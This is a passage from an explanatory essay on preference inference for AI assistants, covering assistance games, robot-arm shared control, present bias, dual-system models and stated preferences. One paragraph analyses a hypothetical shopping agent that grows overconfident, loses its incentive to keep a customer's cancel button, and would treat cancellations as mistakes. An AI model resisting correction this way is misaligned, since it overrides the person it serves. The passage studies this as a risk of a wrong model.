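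To choose a move, the program runs many imagined continuations. In each one it picks an assistant action, draws a human action from its predictions, and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses it thinks possible:

estimated reward = Σ over θ of R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) × predicted probability of θ

An action scores well if it would be right for most of the houses the person is likely to be building, and badly if it depends on an uncertain guess. The assistant can therefore dig out the foundation as soon as the person has outlined it, and leave the decorations until it knows more. Training repeats this search over many games and adjusts the network to match what happened and what the search recommended. The trained network did just as well without the search.

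The assistant also needs a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Those designed only to maximise reward built about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people built 25% in the same time. Models that imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well but worked too slowly, reaching 8–10%. The best compromise used imitation to suggest actions and search to choose among them, and reached about 26%. With that simulated person, the assistant reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179.

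Sixteen people then each built the same house five times: once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. Some were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the participant broke a single block, it worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

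This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a scale many researchers had thought impractical, but weaker evidence that they beat other ways of training assistants. The imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions with a human helper, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply to this game. The participants could also see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted and had no reason to change their minds.

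### A robot arm that guesses what its user is doing

Goals change more often in a kitchen, where someone may open the oven, put food in and then wipe a plate. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built an assistant for people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. A language model looks at a description of the scene and suggests goals that make sense at that moment, and it revises the list as things change. The system then compares the joystick's movement with the movement that each goal would call for, and updates its beliefs:

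new weight ∝ exp(β × (similarity of the two directions + 1)) × old weight

This is the Boltzmann model again, with direction of movement in place of utility. Each goal's weight is capped at 95% to prevent overconfidence. Once a goal's weight passes 80%, the robot starts to help, but it contributes only a tenth of the movement, so the user can always overrule it. If the joystick points away from every goal on the list, the robot returns full control to the user.

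Twelve people used the arm for tabletop tasks. With this system, they completed about as many tasks as with the joystick alone and took about as long, but spent less of that time steering. Eleven of the twelve preferred it to the three alternatives. One alternative predicted a single goal and then carried out the task by itself, and users complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." Another was told the goal out loud, yet eight people ranked it last, and some said it often resisted their inputs. With so few participants, the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people value an assistant's readiness to yield control as well as its guesses.

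### When the model of the person is wrong

An assistant can learn from behaviour only if it has a roughly correct model of how goals lead to behaviour. In the Minecraft experiments, assistants trained with the reward-maximising simulated people did worst when they worked with other simulated people.

Corrections are also harder to interpret than they look. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 occasions when 120 people took hold of a robot arm as it tried to put shapes into matching holes. Many models assume, following the Boltzmann rule, that people step in when the robot's path becomes inefficient. Adding other factors, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the target, predicted the interventions better. The same researchers had earlier found that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more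 competent. An assistant that treats every correction as proof of a mistake would misjudge such people.

The timing of a correction can still help a robot infer the person's goal. It helped early in a correction, when the robot had sensed only the first push, except when the analysis included corrections from the very end of the movement. Once the person had let go of the arm, its position was enough to infer the goal and timing added nothing. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) followed up with 876 of the corrections and found that a method using both when and how people intervened also worked for people whose data it had not seen. Both analyses used recordings, so neither shows that using timing would make a robot behave better.

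A wrong model can also remove the assistant's reason to accept correction. The shopping agent in the earlier example is 70% sure its customer wants cigarettes. If each purchase multiplies the odds by e, as each crisps evening did, two more purchases take the agent to about 95%, and it stops asking. Suppose it also expects the customer to misuse the cancel button one time in ten, by cancelling an order they want or keeping one they don't. At 70%, the agent expects to score 5.2 points with the button and 2.5 without it. At 95%, it expects 8.2 with the button and 8.8 without, so it no longer has a reason to keep it. If the customer bought those two packets out of habit while trying to quit, the agent would have become confident for a bad reason and would then treat the customer's attempts to cancel as mistakes.

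### When the goal does not stay fixed

The standard game draws θ once, at the start. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it change from round to round, but only on a schedule fixed before play begins. They prove that learning is fundamentally limited if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant changed what people want. Fu and colleagues handle changing goals well, but their users finished with one goal before moving on to the next.

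The smoker's resolution on Sunday to quit conflicts with the request for cigarettes on Monday. If the agent treats the latest instruction as a correction, it follows Monday's request. If it treats both as noisy evidence about a single set of preferences θ, the many purchases outweigh the few resolutions. To interpret Monday's request differently, the agent needs some account of how cravings affect choices. The assistance game doesn't specify one, so whoever models the person has to supply it.

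A similar problem arises when people want help now but also want to be able to do the task themselves later. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner drone pilot will rely on an assistant that steers round every obstacle, and so may never learn to fly. They therefore replace the shared reward with one based on how well the learner would fly alone, so their coach sometimes steps back and lets the learner crash. In a study of 33 people, 40 minutes with this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. An assistance game could in principle include future skill in θ if the learner cares about it, but the learner's behaviour while being helped would give the assistant little sign of it.

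*The Specification Trap* raises a more basic objection. An assistant in this game is unsure which utility function a person has, but it assumes the person has one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values cannot be measured on a common scale, and if he was right, that function doesn't exist. A partial solution is to let the assistant consider incomplete rankings, like the one Bernheim and Rangel build from conflicting choices, and have it consult the person whenever two options are unranked. But J is an average of numerical scores, so the designer would also need a new rule for deciding when a question is worth asking.

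## The case for modelling how people go wrong

The Boltzmann rule treats a person's mistakes as random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a long record, but a smoker's lapses are all errors in the same direction. Some researchers therefore build such systematic errors into the choice model and then infer preferences as before.

### Plans that reverse as the day approaches

The smoker who resolves on Sunday to quit and buys a packet on Monday shows *present bias*, which means giving extra weight to immediate rewards, so that plans made in advance are later abandoned. The best-known model of it is *hyperbolic discounting*. It multiplies the value of a reward that is d days away by

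1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how strongly delay reduces the value. With k = 1, the choice between a smaller sum and a larger one a day later depends on how far off they both are:

| Choice | Value of $100 | Value of $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 now or $110 tomorrow | 100 | 110/2 = 55 |
| $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |

The person takes the $100 now, but plans to wait for the $110 when both payments are a month away. On day 30 the person abandons the plan, because the choice is now the same as in the first row. The first day of waiting halves a reward's value, whereas the wait from day 30 to day 31 reduces it by only about 3%. With these sums, the preference switches when the earlier payment is nine days away.

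Becker and Murphy's rational smoker discounts *exponentially*, so each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. This smoker may care very little about the future, but will never reverse a plan simply because the time to act has arrived.

### Walking past the donut shop

Whether a person with present bias gives in to temptation can depend on whether they see it coming. Economists call people *naive* if they expect to stick to today's plan, and *sophisticated* if they correctly predict how they will choose later. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary people looking for somewhere to eat. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but it passes a donut shop and she ends up there instead. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

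Suppose that a donut is worth 4 points and a meal at the café is worth 6, that k = 1, and that each step takes one unit of time. The donut shop is seven steps away. The café is nine steps away by a path past the shop's door, or ten by a detour that stays well clear of it.

| Where the person is | Donut | Café by the short path | Café by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4/8 = 0.50 | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/11 = 0.55 |
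| At the donut shop's door | 4 | 6/3 = 2 | – |

Alice picks the short path because 0.60 is the highest number in the first row. At the door, a donut is worth twice as much to her as the café, so she goes in. Beth knows that the short path will end in a donut, which is worth only 0.50 from where she is standing, so she takes the detour.

Evans and colleagues write the value of taking action a in situation s, seen from d steps beforehand, as

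EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the undiscounted utility, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the next action. When the person acts, d is zero. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. A naive person predicts it using a delay of d + 1, as if they would still be looking at the donut from a distance when they reached it. A sophisticated person predicts it using a delay of zero, which is how they will choose when they get there. Both choose by the Boltzmann rule, so they also make some random mistakes.

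If there were no detour, Beth would go straight for a donut, unless she liked the café enough to trust herself to walk past the shop. With the numbers above, the café would have to be worth more than 12.

### Working backwards from the walk

An observer who sees only the walk must infer together the person's utilities, their beliefs about the restaurants, how steeply they discount the future, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of present bias. Evans and colleagues do this by applying Bayes' rule to combinations of these unknowns.

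Alice's walk is hard to explain without temptation. Another, identical donut shop was closer to where she started, so if she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone there. If she had simply wanted the café, she would have kept going. The model therefore infers that she is either very erratic or naive.

If Alice is naive, her lapse reveals quite a lot about her preferences. In the example above, where the donut is worth 4, she heads for the café only if the café is worth more than 5 to her, and gives in at the door only if it is worth less than 12. If someone without present bias walked to the café, we would learn only that it was worth more than 4 to them. Alice's lapse still leaves a range of possible values, between 5 and 12, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies this kind of ambiguity.

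Another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading to a noodle shop on her route, not knowing it was closed, and settled for the café. This requires both that she likes noodles and that she believed the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her walk is not evidence of whether she likes noodles. Keeping track of these combinations of preference and belief lets an observer see which further fact would settle the question.

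In one example, the same person makes three trips, choosing the donut shop twice and the café once. A model that includes present bias gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, even though they chose donuts more often. The trip to the café was the long detour, which makes little sense for someone who would rather have a donut, while a café-lover with present bias might still make the two donut trips. A model without present bias infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

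A probability of 0.59 is high enough to make asking the user worthwhile, but too low for an assistant to start refusing donut orders. An assistant that counted choices might never have asked.

### What agreement with human judges can show

Evans and colleagues tested the model by asking people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people had already seen two trips that suggested the walker liked the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, people who had not seen those trips wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model's three leading explanations for each walk matched theirs.

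Another 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the café. That figure is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the model's 0.59, which is a degree of confidence. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. If people just counted choices, almost everyone would have picked the donut shop, so the result is good evidence that many people don't. It does not show that people can reliably spot a preference hidden by temptation.

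There is also no way to check whether the judges were right, because the walker was a drawing with no preferences of its own. Their agreement with the model shows that it explains behaviour somewhat as people do, but people's explanations may be wrong. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared the predictions of several language models, including GPT-4o, with a large set of real human decisions. The language models predicted more rational choices than people made, and human observers also expect others to act rationally. A model of choice could therefore agree with human judges because it makes the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues themselves call for some standard other than human judgement.

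### Two systems with different goals

Hyperbolic discounting explains a lapse by its timing. Dual-system models explain it as a compromise between a fast, automatic process, called system 1, and a slower, deliberate one, called system 2. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives the example of a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. Each system has its own reward function:

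| | Donut | Kale smoothie |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 0 |
| System 2 | −1 | 1 |

Overriding system 1 takes effort, and the effort grows with how much system 1 would lose. The person picks the option with the highest value of

system 2's reward − ψ × (system 1's best available reward − system 1's reward from this option)

where ψ is how hard self-control is for this person. The donut scores −1, since it needs no self-control, and the smoothie scores 1 − ψ. The person therefore drinks the smoothie if ψ is below 2 and eats the donut if it is above 2.

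Suppose the person instead chooses today what to eat tomorrow. System 1 discounts the future more heavily than system 2, so a donut tomorrow takes less effort to resist. If a day's delay multiplies system 1's rewards by 0.6 and system 2's by 0.99, the person chooses the smoothie whenever ψ is below 2 × 0.99/0.6, or 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 will eat a donut if asked now but order a smoothie for tomorrow, and may want to make the order impossible to change. A tool that people use to restrict their own later choices is called a *commitment device*. A fully rational person would never pay for one, so signs that someone has done so are useful evidence for an observer, as is Beth's detour.

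Peysakhovich simulated such people on a grid with one donut and one smoothie, and gave the records to several inference methods. Ordinary IRL inferred that these people liked donuts, because those who started near the donut ate it. An assistant relying on this result would give them a donut when they would rather have had nothing. Methods that used the right dual-system model inferred that only system 1 favoured donuts. Peysakhovich ran two versions of the simulation, one in which system 1 takes account of the self-control the person will exercise later and one in which it does not. When Peysakhovich applied each version's model to the other version's records, one model still ranked the options correctly, but the other gave the same wrong result as ordinary IRL.

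An assistant can use this method to decide what to do only if we assume that system 2's goals are the person's real ones. Peysakhovich states this assumption, and Evans and colleagues make a similar one when they treat undiscounted utilities as the person's preferences. Both seem reasonable for someone trying to quit smoking, but less so for a dieter who would be miserable if they were never allowed a donut. Some researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data instead, though there is a proof that observation alone cannot separate biases from values.

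### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that people with some biases are often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational person. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of whatever follows. They then produced a range of biases by changing one part of the equation at a time. For instance, shortening the planning horizon gives short-sightedness, and inflating the probability of good outcomes gives optimism.

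They then simulated people with each bias in small, randomly generated problems and measured how well an observer who knew the bias could infer the reward function. With enough data, every kind of bias except one modelled on loss aversion could, at the right strength, make inference better than it was with perfectly rational people.

In their driving example, an observer learns more about a driver's priorities when the driver plans less far ahead. A car has to merge into traffic, and drivers differ in how much they care about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever their priorities. One who plans only three or five steps ahead merges normally if speed matters little to them, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if it matters a lot. There are four possible sets of priorities, so guessing would give the true one a probability of 25%. After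 watching a seven-step driver, the observer still gave it about 25% on a typical trial. This rose to about 44% with a five-step driver and about 50% with a three-step driver.

Random errors can help for a similar reason, since their frequency depends on how strong the preference is. A perfectly rational person who prefers crisps to fruit will take crisps every evening, however strong the preference is. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with α = 1 takes fruit on 27% of evenings if crisps are worth 1 point more, and on 12% if they are worth 2 points more.

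In a related result, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that choices made with incomplete information can reveal more about a person's preferences than choices made with certainty. A doctor who is certain that a patient is having a heart attack will treat the patient, which reveals little about the doctor's priorities. In unclear cases, the doctor has to weigh the risk of unnecessary treatment against the risk of missing a heart attack, and the probability at which the doctor starts treating people shows how heavily each mistake counts. An observer can sometimes recover this trade-off exactly even if the doctor ignores part of the medical record, but the observer needs to know how likely a heart attack really was in each case.

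All these results depend on behaviour that varies with what the person wants. Chan and colleagues found that extreme biases often made inference worse. If a smoker always gives in to cravings, they buy cigarettes whether or not they would like to quit, so it is impossible to infer from the purchases whether they want to quit, even with a perfect model of cravings.

The observer also needs a roughly correct model of the person's bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed that a biased person was merely noisy, inference could become worse than not watching the person at all. For example, a short-sighted person might walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes only random noise will conclude that the two rewards are worth about the same. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough to do much better than assuming noise,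 even when the observer had its strength wrong. All the people in these experiments were simulated, because no one can look up a real person's true reward function to check the answer.

### Why it is worse to overestimate people's rationality

Designers who do not know which biases a person has can still decide how much noise to assume. In the Boltzmann rule, the number α controls this, and many systems simply set it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that setting α too high does much more damage than setting it too low.

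If the person makes no mistakes, a low α does little harm. The true reward function still explains their choices at least as well as any other, and the observer is merely less sure of it than necessary. If the person makes a mistake, a high α can be disastrous, because the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most

exp(−α × how much worse the choice was than the best option)

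This shrinks exponentially as α grows, so a single slip can persuade the observer to reject the truth.

Suppose someone who prefers fruit has a bad week and takes crisps on three evenings out of five. An observer who considers two hypotheses, "prefers crisps" and "prefers fruit", and assumes α = 1 becomes 73% sure that the person prefers crisps. Assuming α = 5 raises this to over 99%, and assuming α = 0.1 lowers it to 52%. An assistant would probably still ask before stocking the kitchen if it were 73% sure, but not if it were 99% sure.

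A low α cannot correct an error that keeps repeating, though. Suppose the open bag on the counter leads the same person to take crisps on 73 evenings out of 100. Even at α = 0.1, the odds in favour of "prefers crisps" reach about 99 to 1. Assuming more noise delays the wrong conclusion, which gives the assistant time to ask, but the assistant will still reach it unless the model includes the open bag's effect on the person's choices.

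Ghosal and colleagues suggest measuring α by giving people a known goal and seeing how well they pursue it. In simulations, this improved inference about short-sighted people, though an observer with a correct model of the bias usually did better still. It did not help with over-optimistic people, whose errors did not resemble any consistent amount of noise. In a study with seven volunteers, measuring α helped when they steered through a grid with slippery controls, but made little difference when they compared two routes, which they did almost perfectly. The method suits tasks that a researcher can assign, but it is much harder to see how it could be applied to something like a desire for cigarettes.

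### People who do not notice everything

Some mistakes, like those of the American pedestrians in Britain, come from inattention rather than temptation. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer from a person's behaviour what that person tends to notice.

They assume that people plan using a simplified picture of the scene that leaves out some of the objects in it. A driver passing another car needs to think about traffic in the next lane but can ignore a car parked at the roadside. The model gives each possible picture a probability:

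P(picture) ∝ exp(value of the plan it leads to − number of objects in it + bias)

A plan's value is how well it would work in the real world, and the subtraction accounts for the effort of paying attention. The bias covers habits of attention. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may watch for ice automatically, while someone from southern California may overlook it. The driver then drives as well as possible given what is in their picture. The observer looks for the habits of attention that make the recorded driving most probable, summing over all the pictures the driver might have had.

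Banerjee and colleagues compared this with IRL, using a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave the IRL method the driver's true preferences, but let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's noise and discounting. It still could not reproduce the behaviour. The original driver used two icy patches about equally often, whereas the IRL version mostly used one of them and sometimes failed to reach the destination. This is encouraging because it means that bad predictions can reveal a wrong model. In the crisps example, by contrast, a model of someone who prefers crisps predicts the record just as well as a model of someone who prefers fruit but gives in to temptation.

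Their own method accurately estimated how much simulated drivers neglected ice and traffic cones, but not how much they neglected parked cars. The simulation penalised hitting a parked car so heavily that even drivers inclined to neglect parked cars attended to them, so this habit rarely showed in their driving. In a more realistic simulator based on recorded road scenes, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three habits of attention.

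These estimates were possible because the researchers already knew what the driver wanted. Rawat and Rust describe a similar study of professional tennis players, which inferred what servers believed about their chances by assuming that they wanted to win the game. An assistant can do the same when the goal is obvious, as it usually is on an icy road. It is harder with someone who keeps scrolling past midnight, because they may have lost track of the time or may be enjoying themselves. Banerjee and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated drivers, and leave inferring attention and goals together to future work.

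### People who are still finding out what they like

Most of these models assume that a person chooses in the same way throughout the record. This assumption fails for a film viewer who is trying out genres, since the early choices are experiments.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, show that a person's experiments can reveal their preferences to an observer who recognises them as experiments. Suppose a person has two buttons, each of which delivers an apple or a banana at random. If they know this, they have no reason to favour either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. But if they don't know it and get an apple on the first press, pressing the same button again suggests that they like apples, while switching suggests that they would rather have a banana.

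An observer that doesn't account for a person's learning is bad at inferring their preferences. In a grid task with 25 possible reward functions, random guessing would give the true one a probability of 4%. When Giles and Chan's observer treated a simulated learner as someone with fixed habits, it gave the true function a probability barely above 4%, even after 181 attempts at the task. Observers that modelled the learning, but were wrong about exactly how it worked, usually did much better.

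Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can be guaranteed to learn from someone who is still learning. The observer sees each action but not its reward, and must keep estimating the reward function. This requires some assumption about the learner, and they consider two. The first is that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, where regret is the gap between the reward from always choosing well and the reward the learner gets. The second is that the learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using reward estimates that become more accurate over time.

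| What the observer tries to recover | Learner whose average regret vanishes | Learner who follows the Boltzmann rule |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open |
| The probability of each action under the Boltzmann rule | Impossible | Open |
| The full reward function | Impossible | Possible |

The positive result for the first kind of learner has a short proof. At each step, the observer predicts that the best action is whatever the learner did last. These predictions repeat the learner's choices one step late, so if the learner's average regret goes to zero, the observer's does too.

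The proof of impossibility uses the example of a viewer who watches only thrillers from the first day. This viewer has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy every genre equally. Both cases produce the same record, so no method can tell them apart, however long the record is. A recommender could safely keep suggesting thrillers to this viewer, but it would have no basis for choosing what to offer once the good ones ran out.

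With a Boltzmann learner, the observer can do better because the learner still sometimes chooses options it likes less. As in the crisps example, how often it chooses each option shows how much it likes that option. The observer takes the logarithm of how often the learner has chosen each action, and under suitable conditions the average error shrinks as the record grows. Finding the best action is still an open problem even though the full reward function is recoverable. This is because the guarantee for the full function applies only once the learner has tried every action, and it is weak if the learner chooses some of them very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a guarantee without these weaknesses exists for the open cases, but they have not proved it.

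Both assumptions about the learner imply that experience brings people closer to choosing what is good for them. That is plausible for film genres, because people quickly and clearly find out when they have chosen one they don't enjoy. But the smoker who resolves every Sunday to quit and gives in every Monday has plenty of experience and has not improved, so neither guarantee applies. An observer who copied this smoker's latest action would keep recommending cigarettes.

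## The case for looking beyond behaviour to what people say and endorse

An assistant could ask the smoker what they want instead of inferring it from their purchases. Some researchers want assistants to rely much more on what people say they want, because the same behaviour fits too many possible preferences. A more radical group argues that preferences are the wrong thing for an assistant to aim at, whether it learns them from actions or from words.

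### What a record of choices leaves out

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made an influential case against relying on choice alone. His paper *Rational Fools* (1977) pointed out that if a preference is defined as whatever a person chooses, anyone who chooses consistently will appear to be maximising their own utility, even someone who gives away everything they own. Explaining choices by preferences defined this way is also circular. A smoker bought cigarettes because they preferred them, and we know they preferred them because they bought them. Sen accepted that inconsistent choices could still show the theory to be false, but thought it explained very little.

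Sen objected that this approach assumes too little, because choices are not the only evidence of what people want, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. In a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes, he lists four things that economists expect a single ranking to represent: a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices. He adds that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool." We need them to describe the smoker, who buys cigarettes, is worse off for it and believes they ought to stop.

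Sen later went further, arguing in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or values. In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest's preference seems to have reversed, until we learn that the guest thinks it rude to take the last apple. Ben's two weeks of shopping, which failed the consistency test, may have a similar explanation. If he was buying crisps for a children's party in the first week, his purchases make sense, but nobody could tell that from the receipts.

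Sen's remedy was to add "introspection and discussion" to the evidence, a phrase Brown (2026) quotes in *Recommended Selves*. Brown applies the point to social media. Someone who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds may enjoy videos of the second kind. The video may also have caught their eye even though they like both kinds equally, or even though they think it a waste of time and would rather see the first kind or something else. They may have hated it and watched anyway, or they may have looked up to talk to their spouse. The platform records the same twelve seconds in every case, but asking the person one question could rule out most of these explanations.

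### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It works well in many ways, such as keeping milk in stock and sometimes ordering a sample of something new that the owner likes. But the owner cannot leave a bag of Doritos unfinished, and used to keep only a few small bags in the house for that reason. The pantry detects that the bags are soon empty, so it orders larger ones, and then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

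The maker of this pantry has no reason to push snacks, because it wants owners to be happy enough in the long run to buy another or recommend it to friends. The problem comes entirely from how the pantry infers what owners want. The small bags were a commitment device, and the pantry undermined it by treating empty bags as a sign of demand.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this an *inversion problem* because the designer has data only on behaviour and must work backwards to a mental state. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew measures how long a sound takes to return, but cannot convert that time into a distance without knowing from physics how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and saltiness. More measurements would not remove the need for the physics. Similarly, more data on eating would help the pantry predict what its owner will eat next, but would not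 show whether the owner will be glad to have eaten it.

So far this agrees with the case for modelling people's errors, but here the model is built from survey answers as well as behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small number of users, with questions that bring out their more deliberate preferences, and learning how the answers relate to behaviour. The designer can then apply that relationship to the many users who never answered a survey. If 50-year-old owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, the pantry can treat the two groups differently.

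A survey can help answer questions that behaviour cannot. In the crisps example, no number of evenings could show whether someone prefers crisps or prefers fruit but is tempted by an open bag. If three in four people with similar records said they would rather have eaten fruit, an assistant could start out 75% sure that a new person prefers fruit. Watching more evenings would not change that figure. This assumes that the people surveyed answered accurately and that the new person resembles them.

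Behaviour can also provide part of the correction, because some actions take more thought than others. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an audit of Facebook, which found that its main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after accounting for users' interest in them. Users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show the same pattern, perhaps because people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. Users may have hidden a bias from the researchers, but a laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase bias supports this explanation without relying on self-reports.

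Kleinberg and colleagues do not expect to recover anyone's true preferences, and doubt that the phrase has a clear meaning. They think an automated pantry would already be much better if it ordered fruit and vegetables with high confidence and treated Doritos as an uncertain choice.

### Habits, wants and shoulds

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, describe how software that learns from behaviour picks up people's habits instead of what they want on reflection. Most smokers want to quit, so a program that learns from their habits will learn a preference they do not endorse. Such software can also mistake the effect of circumstances for a preference. Workers may save more for retirement when the deductions come out of future pay rises rather than present income, so a program would infer that people want to save a lot or a little depending on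 which arrangement its data came from.

Morewedge and colleagues also distinguish "wants", which are rewarding immediately, from "shoulds", which are more rewarding in the long term. They report that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones the service recommends. A system that learns at the moment of choice will nearly always record people choosing wants over shoulds.

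It is less obvious that an assistant should follow the watch list instead. Adding a film takes no effort, and people may do it because they like to think of themselves as someone who would watch it. Morewedge and colleagues themselves mention people who value learning about the economy but feel that sports news is all they can handle after work. An assistant that offered these people only economics in the evening would be acting on a resolution they had sensibly relaxed.

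### What people cannot tell an assistant

Morewedge and colleagues warn against replacing behaviour altogether with stated preferences, because people often cannot explain their own preferences. Someone can know that one plate of nachos is better than another without knowing how they reached that judgement, so their explanation may be a guess. People may also adjust their answers to please whoever is asking, as the smoker might with a doctor. Experiments that compare what people choose with what they say can help measure such errors.

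Brown cites research showing that users often ignore the controls platforms give them for stating their preferences because they don't see the point. Brown argues that this finding applies to existing controls, such as a "see fewer posts like this" button, and that people might be more willing to talk to a recommender in ordinary language. That is plausible, but someone who wants to relax may not want a conversation first.

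Behaviour sometimes reveals things that people could not have told anyone. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. If Netflix had shown her only what she asked for, she might not have had the same prompt to think about it. Such recommendations can also mislead, since a platform may base them on something as irrelevant as a user's neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain why they chose each item.

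A question can also create the preference it is supposed to uncover. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and starts to feel frustrated only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Her answer is sincere, but she might have answered differently if the colleague had asked what she was proudest of.

These problems are worse for a questionnaire than for the kind of discussion Sen had in mind, because a discussion brings out reasons. When the smoker says on Sunday that they want to quit, a defender of choice can reply that this is just one more choice made away from temptation. But if the smoker adds that they get out of breath playing with their daughter, the assistant can tell that a nicotine patch might help and that a cheaper brand of cigarettes would not. On Monday it can ask whether that reason still matters to them, which is a different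 question from whether they want a cigarette.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained how people can be at odds with their own desires by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A *first-order desire* is a desire for something, such as a cigarette. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's desires, such as the wish not to want cigarettes. Frankfurt's addict who wants to be free of the addiction is, in a phrase Brown quotes, a "passive bystander to the forces that move him." On this view, the smoker's wish to quit has a special claim because the smoker identifies with it. In the dual-system models of self-control, system 2 had the same authority, but only by assumption.

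Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rank posts by signals that say little about them. A simplified version of a platform's scoring formula, which Brown takes from other researchers, is

value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

where P means the predicted probability. Suppose a user wishes they spent their evenings learning Spanish but keeps getting drawn into arguments about celebrities. Both posts below come from real accounts and contain neither news nor clickbait, so the penalties are zero.

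| | Like | Comment | Share | Viewing time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity argument | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.20 |
| Spanish lesson | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1.56 |

The formula puts the argument at the top of the feed even though the user is twice as likely to "like" the lesson, and it has no term for what the user wishes they wanted. Better predictions would not change the order, because the predictions are already right.

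Second-order desires can mislead, though. Brown's lawyer wants to paint and does not endorse her desire to please her parents. Suppose instead she had absorbed her parents' views so thoroughly that she was ashamed of wanting to paint and wished the desire would go away. An assistant that always sided with second-order desires would help her get rid of it. Brown's account partly allows for this, because it says being true to oneself takes self-understanding as well as acting on the desires one endorses. But an assistant would then have to judge how well its user understands themselves, which is harder than recording what they endorse.

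### The argument that preferences are the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that better evidence about preferences would still leave an assistant aiming at the wrong thing. Their first premise is that a preference is only a ranking of one option above another, which leaves out the person's reasons for it. Suppose three people buy oat milk instead of cow's milk, one because of an allergy to cow's milk, one out of concern for animals and one for the taste. Their preferences between the two are identical, but an assistant choosing a cheese for each of them should treat them differently.

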